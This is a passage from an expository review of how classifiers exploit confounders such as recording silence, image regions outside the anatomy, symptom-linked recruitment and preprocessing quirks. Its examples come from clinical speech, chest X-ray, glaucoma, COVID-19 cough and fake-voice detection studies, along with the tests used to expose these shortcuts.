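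Neurovoz has two groups of nearly equal size, and always giving the more common answer would score only about 0.35, while tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Its silence score of 0.65, though lower than the 0.74 for depression, is therefore better evidence that the non-speech parts differ between the groups.

Some of the collections are also very small. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them contains three people. Each contributed many recordings, but recordings of one person in one room tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, so the score of 0.90 is based on very few independent cases. Schu and colleagues' TORGO results are more reliable because they tested on all 15 speakers by holding out each in turn, but a different result for one speaker would still change their accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

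The MDVR-KCL test set had about seven people. With the largest feature set, noise removal raised the silence score from 0.52 to 0.87 and lowered the full-recording score from 0.87 to 0.73. It is hard to think of a cue that would produce both changes, and chance is a more likely explanation.

A silence test can also miss a shortcut in the speech itself. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) deleted everything the participants said from transcripts of depression interviews. On an Italian collection, a language model given only the interviewer's words reached an average F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one given only the participant's words. In the English interviews, another model concentrated on questions such as whether the person still goes to therapy. An interviewer asks that only after certain answers, so the question reveals part of what the participant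 has said.

The effect was less consistent on the held-out test set of the original DAIC-WOZ interviews. One kind of model did slightly better with the interviewer's words (0.62 against 0.59), while another did much worse (0.53 against 0.68). A test that removes all speech would also remove the interviewer's questions, so it would not show whether a model relies on them. Developers may need several masks, one for each part of the recording that might reveal the label.

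### When silence is a symptom

Silence can also reveal the label in collections of genuine and fake voices, but clinical recordings pose an extra difficulty because pauses can be a sign of illness. People with Alzheimer's disease, for example, often struggle to find words. In *Automated Speech Features from Logical Memory Delayed Recall Test* (Li, Young and colleagues, 2025), a study of 237 people with an average age of 55, longer pauses between utterances were associated with more tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, on brain scans. In *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* (Hale, He and colleagues, 2025), people with mild cognitive impairment paused for longer than healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. The researchers had removed noise from the audio first, so background sound is unlikely to explain the difference.

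In *Efficient Pause Extraction and Encode Strategy for Alzheimer’s Disease Detection*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on pauses alone. They replaced every 0.03 seconds of audio with a 1 if it contained a voice and a 0 if it did not, which keeps the timing of the pauses and discards all sound. Their best classifier reached about 65% accuracy on both ADReSS and ADReSSo, where roughly half the speakers are patients. The timing of pauses therefore carries a modest signal, but the accuracy is far below the 98.9% from the original Pitt silences.

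The test on the Pitt corpus did the reverse, keeping the sound of the silences and discarding most of their timing. The researchers joined all the silent pieces together and did not give the model their lengths. Some timing may have survived, because each join leaves a small break in the sound, and 35 seconds of silence contains more joins when it is made from short pauses than from long ones. Researchers could rule this out by taking a single unbroken stretch of the same length from each person, ideally from before the participant begins to speak. A model that could still identify the patients would not be relying on their pauses.

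Noise removal also helps to distinguish between the explanations, because it leaves the timing of the pauses unchanged. The fall from 98.9% to 63.1% is therefore strong evidence that background sound, rather than the pattern of pauses, produced most of the Pitt result. It does less to rule out breathing and other faint sounds from the speaker, which noise removal may also suppress. The most convincing evidence would come from new recordings of patients and healthy people in the same room, with the same equipment and in mixed order. If the silence in those recordings still predicted the diagnosis, the model would probably be detecting a symptom.

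Jouaiti and Ma's experiments also did not establish the source of the cue. In TORGO, loudness measurements contributed most to the classifier's answers, which suggested differences in microphone distance or recording level. But after the researchers equalised the loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on the silences, so some other difference remained.

### Hiding the lungs and the optic disc

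With images, researchers can black out the part that a doctor would examine. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs, and images showing only the lungs. Because the outline of a blacked-out lung still reveals its shape, they also made versions that hid or kept a whole rectangle around the lungs.

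Networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle hidden still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five findings, although much of the picture was missing. The lowest AUC was for pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. A baseline that predicted each finding from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks were therefore using additional information from the part of the image outside the rectangle.

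A radiology resident looked at a sample of images with the lungs hidden and identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present in them. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. Fluid around the lungs can also lie partly outside the mask. Pneumonia is therefore a cleaner test than findings like these.

These scores come from networks trained without the lungs, so they show what information the rest of the image contains. Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on full images with parts of the images hidden. For all five findings, those networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. For three findings, the lungs alone gave an AUC near or below 0.5. This test gives more direct evidence of what an ordinary network relies on, but a network may also fail because its training images had no large black areas. Neither test is enough alone, but here both suggested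 a shortcut.

A related check replaces the image instead of masking it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* and found a model that answered "yes" to every question, whichever X-ray it received.

Sourget and colleagues' results for eye photographs were harder to interpret. They used 1,345 photographs of the retina to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc's width with that of the cup, the hollow at its centre. AUC was 0.68 on full photographs, 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc hidden, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc hidden. The network did well with the disc and poorly without it, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for.

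But a network can use the right part of an image and still rely on the wrong feature. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, so it was very sensitive to the size of the visible area and may have been using disc size instead of the cup. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this, because it removes both features. An attribution map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer, has the same limitation.

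A good score with the optic disc hidden can also reflect real disease, so dismissing it as spurious can be an error. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, covered the disc with larger and larger circles and trained a new network each time. AUC fell from 0.94 on full photographs to 0.88 when the circle just covered the disc, and was still 0.87 with the largest circle. On an outside dataset, AUC was 0.87 with full photographs and 0.80 with the largest circle. Glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads across the retina, and the researchers think the networks detected this thinning beyond the disc.

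The result on outside data makes a quirk of the hospital's own cameras an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a confounder that both datasets share, and age is an obvious candidate. Glaucoma was present in 82% of the hospital's photographs from people aged 80 or over, but in only 3% of those from people aged 20 to 39. A network that could estimate age from the rest of the retina would score well without detecting any nerve damage. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age would show how much of the score remains when age is not a cue.

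## COVID-19 from coughs and speech: matching the groups being compared

In matching, researchers choose positive and negative cases so that known confounders are equally common in both groups, then measure how well a model still tells the groups apart. Comparing glaucoma patients with healthy people of the same age is a simple example. A large COVID-19 study, carried out as part of the UK government's pandemic response, shows how much difference matching can make.

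Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that a classifier could detect infection from a cough recorded on a phone. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2024), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues counted 93 such papers by July 2022, 44 of which reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. They suspected that the models were relying on confounders, as some COVID-19 X-ray models had.

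To find out, they collected recordings from 67,842 people between March 2021 and March 2022. Everyone had taken a PCR test, and 23,514 had tested positive. The volunteers recorded coughs, sharp breaths out and a spoken sentence on their own devices, and reported their symptoms. The researchers decided in advance how to divide and analyze the data, so they could not later pick the comparison with the most striking result.

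### How recruitment linked symptoms to infection

The volunteers came from two testing programmes. NHS Test and Trace mostly tested people who had symptoms, had been near an infected person or had tested positive at home. The REACT-1 survey tested a random sample of the population. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the study's design and gives counts for 37,018 submissions made by November 2021.

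| Group | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| With symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| Without symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

Almost all the infected people came from Test and Trace and almost all the uninfected people from REACT-1, partly because Test and Trace at first invited people only after a positive result. A model trained on these data was therefore mostly comparing people who had sought a test with people picked at random. These counts imply that a rule using only the recruitment programme would have an AUC of about 0.97.

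This is recruitment bias, where the way people enter a study creates or strengthens a correlation. COVID-19 causes symptoms in any population, but in this study symptoms also affected who took a test, and so who could volunteer. Infected people who felt well rarely entered the study. Coppock and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing their sample with a general population in which 2% of people are infected. The last column of the table shows the same figures after matching.

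| | Study sample | Illustrative general population | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 33.4% | 1.3% | 46.5% |
| Infected, without symptoms | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 17.5% | 19.6% | 46.5% |
| Uninfected, without symptoms | 47.8% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Correlation of symptoms and infection | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUC of asking "any symptoms?" | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

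In the study sample, 96% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 65% in the illustrative population. This difference explains only part of the gap between the correlations, which are 0.66 in the sample and 0.15 in the population. The correlation also depends on how common infection is, and 35% of the study sample was infected. If 35% of the illustrative population were infected and its symptom rates stayed the same, its correlation would be about 0.45.

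AUC does not depend on how common infection is, so it gives a fairer comparison. A yes-or-no question about symptoms has an AUC of 0.85 in the study sample and 0.73 in the general population. A classifier could therefore reach 0.85 in this study just by recognising who had symptoms.

### How the researchers matched the groups

Coppock and colleagues first sorted the people in their test set into groups. Everyone in a group had the same gender, ten-year age band and recruitment programme. They had also given the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptoms.

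The researchers then kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, chosen at random. If a group had 30 infected people and 4 uninfected ones, for example, they would keep 4 of each. They would drop a group with only infected people. The remaining people formed a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. In both halves 93% had symptoms, so asking about symptoms no longer helped to tell them apart.

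The researchers tried three kinds of classifier, and a pretrained audio network applied to the spoken sentence did best on the random split. The table gives this network's AUC on five test sets. The researchers trained it on a random sample of the data for the random split and on one common training set for the other four.

| Test set | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 |
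| Harder split, with some languages and places held out | 11,121 | 0.800 |
| People recruited later | 30,824 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 |
| Matched, recruited later | 4,196 | 0.621 |

The network still had an AUC of 0.818 on people recruited later. They had entered through the same two programmes, so symptoms and infection were still closely linked. When the researchers matched the later recruits too, the AUC fell to 0.621.

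A matched test can make a model look slightly worse than it is. If the network gives higher scores to everyone with a cough, the differences between groups add noise when the researchers pool the groups. Coppock and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUC separately within each of the 88 largest groups. For 84 of them, the 95% confidence interval included 0.62, so pooling had not hidden much better performance.

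### What the remaining accuracy could mean

An AUC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644) is still better than guessing. The network may have detected some effect of the virus on the voice, or it may have used confounders that the matching did not control for.

Pigoli and colleagues provide evidence that the matching was incomplete. They trained a logistic regression model on the participants' details and symptoms, without audio. Its AUC was 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on the matched set. Perfect matching on all of this information would have lowered the AUC to about 0.50. The matching did not cover several recorded symptoms, such as fever, fatigue and loss of taste, and people in the same ten-year age band can still differ in age. Some of these remaining differences, such as fatigue, might be audible. A classifier using standard acoustic measurements scored 0.60 on the matched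 set, almost the same as the model without audio.

Coppock and colleagues also looked for unrecorded confounders. In one analysis, they replaced each infected person's acoustic measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound that only infected people make. The AUC of the classifier using acoustic measurements fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and the researchers took the remaining performance above chance (0.50) as a sign of unmeasured confounding. But an effect of infection could also remain if uninfected people sometimes make the same sounds. If the virus made people somewhat hoarser, for example, the most similar uninfected person would probably be hoarse too, so the classifier could still use hoarseness to tell the groups apart. The researchers call these analyses inconclusive.

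The network may also have scored low because it learned to recognise symptoms and missed a fainter sign of infection. When the researchers trained it on matched people instead, its AUC on the matched test set rose only slightly, to 0.635, which suggests that it had not missed a strong signal. But the matched training set had 5,198 people, compared with 25,897 in the full one, and the network might need more data to learn a faint signal.

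### Comparing the model with a questionnaire

A model can be free of shortcuts and still be no more useful than the simplest available alternative. For example, a classifier might detect only coughing. COVID-19 causes coughing, so the link is not an accident of data collection. But people can say whether they have a cough, so recording them would add nothing.

Coppock and colleagues sampled people from their test data to imitate a general population. They chose the samples so that 65% of the infected people and 10%, 20% or 30% of the uninfected people had symptoms, and they balanced age and gender. They then compared the audio network with a model that used only symptoms and personal details, and with one that also used the audio.

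| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio only | Symptoms and personal details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The symptom questionnaire did better than the recording in every version. It also did better on a separate collection, where symptoms scored 0.79 and audio 0.68 in a population built the same way. A symptom questionnaire is a real alternative to a cough test, unlike the simple hospital-only rule for pneumonia X-rays, which no doctor would use to diagnose patients.

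Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03 in the middle row, a difference too large to explain by chance. The paper's title, which reports no evidence of improvement over symptom checkers, therefore fits audio alone better than the combination. It is less clear that the gain came from detecting infection, because the researchers do not mention balancing the recruitment programmes in this simulated population, and audible differences between the two sets of volunteers may have contributed.

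They also estimated what such a gain would be worth. If missing an infected person causes no extra infections, the average benefit per person tested, measured in infections prevented, is

π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε

where π is the share of people infected, R is the number of people each of them would otherwise infect, and ε is the cost of isolating one person. Sensitivity is the share of infected people the test flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears.

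In the illustrative general population, the yes-or-no symptom question has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. With 2% infected and R at 1.5, asking it prevents about 15 infections per 1,000 people if ε is 0.02. If ε is 0.2, the harm of isolating so many healthy people outweighs the benefit, leaving a net loss equivalent to 22 infections. Coppock and colleagues found that adding audio to the questionnaire helped under some combinations of these values but not others, so a higher AUC did not guarantee a more useful test.

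### Objections to matching on symptoms

Matching on symptoms can remove real signal. If infection makes people cough, a model that detects coughing is detecting an effect of the disease, but it can't use this to tell the groups apart when both cough equally often. Coppock and colleagues reply that it is simpler to ask people about symptoms than to infer them from a recording. They wanted to know whether infection changes the voice in ways people can't notice themselves. They accept that their reply doesn't apply when a system monitors people passively or when people have a reason to lie.

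The reply is also weaker when people don't recognise their own symptoms. According to *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*, about half of people with confirmed tuberculosis report no symptoms in population-wide screening, and some may have a cough they haven't noticed or mentioned. A device that counts coughs could be useful for them, even though coughing is an ordinary symptom. Developers should match on symptoms if the system's users will already know they have them, but matching on a symptom the system is supposed to detect would hide its value.

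Matching also discards data. The matched test set kept only 16% of the people in the set it came from, and the confidence interval for the AUC was about three times as wide as on the random split. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for this when recruiting, so that enough comparable people enter the study. Pigoli and colleagues suggest checking the balance during recruitment and trying harder to find people from underrepresented groups, which here would have meant people with symptoms who tested negative.

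### Matching in later studies

Some later researchers have reused the British data without the matched comparison needed to interpret the scores. *RespiraMFM* (Siam, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.910 on the harder but unmatched split, using a model that combines audio with a written description of the person's symptoms. Pigoli and colleagues' logistic regression had scored 0.89 on the same split without any audio. The two models may have used different personal details, but a model can evidently score nearly as high without a recording.

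He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, did use the matched test set. Three pretrained audio networks scored between 0.538 and 0.577 on it, about the same as the older classifiers had scored on coughs. Following the first stage of Siam and colleagues' method, He and colleagues then trained another component to link each recording to a written profile of the speaker. Compared with training on profiles swapped between people with the same diagnosis, training on the correct profiles made speakers' profiles easier to identify. It did not consistently improve disease detection on matched test sets from four collections, although the results do not rule out a modest benefit.

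Balancing only age and gender can leave the main confounder in place. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) balanced two public cough collections, Coswara and COUGHVID, by age and gender, and used only healthy people as negative cases. They excluded people from COUGHVID who had symptoms but no COVID-19 diagnosis, although including them could have shown whether a model detects COVID-19 or illness in general. Their best AUC was 0.82 on Coswara and 0.63 on COUGHVID. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. The age balance was also incomplete, because Coswara had too few healthy older people. The balanced data contained 94 infected and 40 healthy people aged 60 or over.

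A dataset can also be described as balanced when it isn't. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) examined a Swedish dataset for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that becomes more common with age. Its collectors had described the patients and healthy volunteers as matched on age, with average ages of 72.04 and 72.13. But when each person was counted once, the patients were almost eight years older on average. One 80-year-old healthy volunteer had supplied about a quarter of all the recordings, which raised the healthy group's average when Kafentzis and Arvaniti calculated it per recording.

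They excluded that volunteer and trained models on the remaining 67 people. A model given only age had an AUC of 0.709, slightly above the 0.696 of a model given only sound. They then repeatedly paired each patient with a healthy person no more than two years older or younger, which gave about 24 pairs per sample. In these matched samples, the age model's AUC fell to 0.531, while the sound model's was 0.717. Matching therefore does not always remove most of a model's apparent performance. However, the interval around 0.717 is wide, from 0.552 to 0.859, and differences in recording conditions could still explain the result.

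Kafentzis and Arvaniti also recommend measuring how well the confounder predicts the disease in the matched sample. Age alone scored 0.510 there, which confirms that the matching worked for age. Comparing average ages would be a weaker check, because two groups can have the same average but very different spreads.

Matching cannot help much when the groups barely overlap. In *Automatic Cough Analysis for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), the 118 patients had a median age of 71 and the 109 healthy people a median age of 45. Three-quarters of the patients were over 62, while three-quarters of the healthy people were under 58. At least 58% of the patients had smoked, compared with 21% of the healthy group. Pairing patients with healthy people of the same age and smoking history would mean discarding most participants, so a convincing comparison would probably require recruiting more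 people.

Tuberculosis research has similar problems. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* notes that many cough studies select patients and healthy people separately, so both groups may differ from the people who would come for screening. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) report that many studies do not make clear whether they tested their models only on people absent from the training data, a separate flaw that matching would not correct.

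Researchers can avoid much of the problem by recruiting everyone in the same way. The CAGE-TB study in Uganda, described in *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage*, collected cough recordings from 767 people who had all come to a clinic with possible symptoms of tuberculosis. A model cannot score well on such a group just by separating ill people from well ones. Symptom severity may still differ between people with and without tuberculosis, so researchers would also need to compare the model with a questionnaire.

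## Fake-voice detectors: changing one property of the recording

Researchers can control for a confounder by matching the people they compare. In an intervention test, they instead keep the same inputs, change one suspected cue and measure how the model's performance changes. Fake-voice detectors, which try to tell real speech from speech that software has synthesised or altered, suit this test well because researchers can cut or add silence without changing the words.

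### Silence in the ASVspoof recordings

Many of these detectors learn from ASVspoof, a series of public collections of real and fake speech made for research competitions. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that real recordings in the 2019 collection began and ended with much longer silences than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech programs usually learn from recordings with the silence at each end cut off, so their output has little silence before or after the words. Unlike in the clinical recordings, where the sound of the silence revealed the diagnosis, the length of the silence alone was enough to identify many of the fakes.

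Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each recording and labels it fake if the score passes a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to catch more fakes also mislabels more real recordings. The EER is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of real recordings labelled fake equals the share of fakes labelled real. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing. Above 50%, the detector tends to score real recordings as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

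Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it reached an EER of 15.1%. They also trained a full detector on the unaltered recordings. Its EER was 7.4% on the original test recordings, but rose to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from both ends of those recordings.

The competition's organisers confirmed the problem on other teams' systems. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that, without telling participants, the organisers removed everything except speech from a hidden part of the next test set. The ten best systems did much worse on this part, especially on text-to-speech fakes. Their performance fell less on voice conversion, which turns a recording of one speaker into another's voice and keeps the original pauses.

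Silence can be a fair cue, because silence in a real recording contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesis program may fail to imitate. Both papers accept this noise as possible evidence of a fake, but treat the length of the silence as an accident of how people built the collection.

### A few milliseconds at the start of a video

A similar flaw turned up in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two widely used collections of real and fake videos. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that videos with fake sound and pictures began with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while the real ones had sound from the start. They suspect the silence arose because the fake audio was slightly shorter than the video. In FakeAVCeleb, according to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), the silence appears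 in every type of fake that has fake audio.

Ranking videos by the length of their opening silence gave an AUC above 0.98 on both collections. Smeu and colleagues then tested three existing detectors before and after trimming this silence from the test videos.

| Method | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence length alone | 0.984 | 0.548 | 0.982 | 0.506 |
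| RawNet2, audio only | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.881 |
| MDS, audio and video | 0.904 | 0.738 | 0.992 | 0.549 |
| AVAD, trained on real videos only | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.529 | 0.529 |

MDS's performance fell almost to chance on AV-Deepfake1M. AVAD's did not change, as expected, because it was trained without any fakes and so could not have learned to link silence with them. But AVAD was close to chance on AV-Deepfake1M all along, so not relying on this cue did not make it a good detector.

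RawNet2's performance fell only slightly on FakeAVCeleb when the researchers trimmed the silence at the start of the videos, although that silence separated real from fake almost perfectly. RawNet2 may have learned actual signs of synthesis. But the silence at the end also separated real from fake, with an AUC above 0.99, and the researchers did not trim it. Changing one cue does not test whether a detector relies on another cue that is left in place.

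The cue also reverses between collections. Long opening silences suggest real speech in ASVspoof but fake speech in these videos, so a detector that learned the ASVspoof rule could do worse than chance on other collections.

### Separating a shortcut from domain shift

A drop in performance after a change to the recording could come from a shortcut or from domain shift. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) used a causal diagram to separate the two. The diagram starts with the source of the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis program. The source determines whether the recording is real or fake and leaves two kinds of trace in the sound.

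Synthesis leaves marks in fake speech, such as irregularities in the generated sound waves, and a good detector should use these. Fake and real recordings can also differ because of incidental choices in preparing them, such as how much silence to keep or how loud to make the result. A phone line or compression format also affects the sound but has nothing to do with whether the speech is real. The detector receives only the finished sound, turns it into an internal representation and bases its answer on that.

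In this framework, a detector has a shortcut if an incidental cue is statistically linked to the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on that cue even when the marks of synthesis stay the same. Domain shift, by contrast, comes from a change in something like the phone line, which can hide or distort useful evidence.

The second condition requires only that the detector encode the cue, and some of the hospital networks encoded the machine without relying on it. An intervention test goes further because it measures changes in the detector's answers.

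### Finding candidate cues

Researchers can check the first condition without a detector. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording, including the length of its silences, its loudness and its signal quality. They then compared how each property was distributed among real and fake recordings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

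JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all possible values, of P × log₂(P/M). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The X-ray marker in the invented example, present on 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones, would have a divergence of 0.53.

The silence measurements separated real from fake strongly in both the training and the test recordings of the 2019 collection, less well in the 2021 test set, and hardly at all in the test set of ASVspoof 5, the latest edition. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that the organisers had removed the silence at both ends of those recordings. A cue that is strong in training and weak in a later test is a good candidate for a shortcut, but this method can find only cues that somebody has thought to measure.

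### Thirteen changes to the recordings

For the second condition, Rubio and colleagues made 13 separate changes to the test recordings.

| Property | Changes |
|---|---|
| Silence | Add 4 seconds of digital silence or white noise, at the start or at the end |
| Frequency | Remove 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz; reduce the sampling rate to 8 kHz |
| Loudness and noise | Add white noise at three strengths; set the peak volume to about 0.65 or 0.45 |

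They made each change first to the fakes only and then to all recordings. Adding silence is the cleanest of these tests because it leaves the speech intact, whereas removing a band of frequencies may also remove real evidence of synthesis.

They tested five versions of a detector built on a large pretrained speech network. Some were trained on recordings with artificial noise added, and others on recordings with a broader set of random alterations that included trimming the silence.

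To measure the damage, they used a detection cost with the settings of the 2019 competition. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, it is

cost = 1.9 × (share of real recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a real recording: (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. A detector that accepted everything would have a cost of 1. Rubio and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the lowest cost on the unaltered test recordings and kept it fixed. They then calculated

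relative degradation = (cost after the change − clean cost) / clean cost

### What the relative figure hides

The next table shows the results of adding digital silence to the start of the fakes. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. All rows except the last use the 2019 test set.

| Training | Clean cost | Relative degradation | Cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
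| 2019 data, added noise | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 | +0.25 |
| 2019 data, alterations including trimming | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, added noise | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, alterations including trimming | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 2019 data, added noise (2021 test set) | 0.302 | +0.57 | 0.47 | +0.17 |

The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, an increase of 63.73 times its clean value. The real recordings had not changed, so all of the increase came from fakes. The detector had missed almost none of them before and now missed about a quarter. This is strong evidence that it relied on silence.

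The second detector's cost rose by 49%, from 0.203 on clean recordings to about 0.30. The first detector's relative degradation was 130 times as large, but its absolute increase was only about two and a half times as large, and its final cost was still lower. Because a clean cost near zero can inflate relative degradation, Rubio and colleagues also report the clean costs.

The absolute increase can also mislead, because a weaker detector has more fakes close to the cut-off, so even a small change in scores can push many of them across it. Reporting how far the scores moved relative to their normal spread would make the detectors easier to compare.

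The choice of measure affects two of the paper's conclusions. Rubio and colleagues report that the first detector's sensitivity fell sharply on the 2021 test set, where real and fake recordings differ less in silence. The relative increase in cost fell from 63.73 to 0.57, but the absolute increase fell only from 0.25 to 0.17. Most of the drop in the relative figure came from dividing by a much larger clean cost.

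They also conclude that adding more data did not remove the shortcut. The third row supports this, although the extra data seem to have weakened the shortcut. The ASVspoof 5 training recordings still had the silence imbalance that the organisers had removed from the test recordings, and adding these training recordings to the 2019 data even increased the divergence between real and fake. The resulting detector still got much worse when the fakes gained silence, but its cost rose by 0.09 instead of 0.25.

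The added silence probably did not displace the speech from the detector's input. The detector takes about four seconds of sound, and the researchers added four seconds of silence, so almost no speech would have been left if they had added the silence at the start and then shortened each recording. But when they added silence to all recordings, the first detector's cost was still about 0.26. A detector that received only silence could not have separated the classes, and its cost would have been at least 1.

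### Did trimming remove the shortcut?

Rubio and colleagues describe the detectors trained with trimming as "fully decoupled" from the silence cue, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. For the second detector, all four ways of adding silence or noise to the fakes raised the cost, by 36% to 49% of its clean value. When they made the same changes to real and fake recordings together, the cost fell slightly, but silence still made the detector more likely to classify both kinds of recording as real. With opening silence, it missed about 10 percentage points more fakes and rejected about 6 points fewer real recordings. The cost fell because rejecting a real recording counts almost twice as much as missing a fake.

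The detector trained with trimming on both collections reacted the other way. White noise at the start of the fakes lowered its cost, but the same noise at the start of all recordings raised the cost by 2.47 times its clean value, to about 0.91. The difference implies that the detector rejected about 38 percentage points more of the real recordings. Part of this may reflect a general sensitivity to noise, which this detector also showed when noise covered the speech. But pure digital silence also raised its cost, by 0.98 times the clean value.

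Training with trimming greatly reduced one detector's dependence on silence, but silence still affected both detectors. Trimming may not account for the whole reduction, because the same training also added echo, background noise and compression, and shifted recordings in time.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, isolated the effect of trimming. They kept a pretrained speech network fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of one of its layers at a time, with or without silence at the ends of the recordings. They then tested each classifier both ways. These are the EERs for one of the better layers on the 2019 test set:

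| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Removing silence from the test recordings worsened the first classifier's performance by 6.27 points and the second's by only 0.62. The same pattern held for all 12 layers. The effect also varied by type of fake, as one would expect if silence were the cause. Performance worsened most on certain text-to-speech fakes, while one type of voice conversion became easier to detect.

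Trimming did not completely remove the cue here either. A simple classifier that used only the lengths of the silences had an EER of 18.8% before trimming and 33% to 36% afterwards, still better than guessing. A short sound before a pause can stop the trimming program too early, so the pause stays in the recording. A stricter setting removes more silence but may also cut quiet speech.

These results also help explain why trimming silence makes a detector look worse on ASVspoof. Much of the accuracy it loses there was probably never useful on other recordings. On ASVspoof, the classifier trained and tested without silence had four times the error of the one trained and tested with it. On In-the-Wild, a separate collection of recordings of public figures, the classifier trained without silence did slightly better, with an EER of 15.1% against 18.3%. The interval for that difference just includes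 zero, though trimming produced clearer gains at several other layers.

### Why codecs point to domain shift

For comparison, Rubio and colleagues needed a change that hurts detectors without involving a shortcut. They used codecs, the programs that compress speech for phone and internet calls. The 2021 test set contains speech sent through several codecs. The detectors trained on the 2019 data with noise and with trimming had similar relative increases in cost from codecs (0.81 and 0.68), although silence had affected them very differently.

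The reasoning is that the organisers had applied codecs to both real and fake speech, so no detector could have gained from learning to treat a codec as a sign of a fake. Compression makes all the detectors worse because it damages evidence they all need, whereas a shortcut hurts mainly the detectors that learned it.

This pattern is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive on its own. If every detector had learned the same shortcut, removing the cue would make them all perform worse. Domain shift can also affect some detectors more than others, for instance when only one was trained on compressed speech. The diagnosis therefore also requires checking whether the cue was linked to the label in the training data.

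The same codec can cause either problem. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the 2019 recordings. An older statistical detector had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. When they applied MP3 compression to only the real recordings, in both training and testing, its EER fell to zero. When they compressed the real recordings in training and the fakes in testing, it rose to 99.99%. Compression was a nearly perfect shortcut because it was tied to the label.

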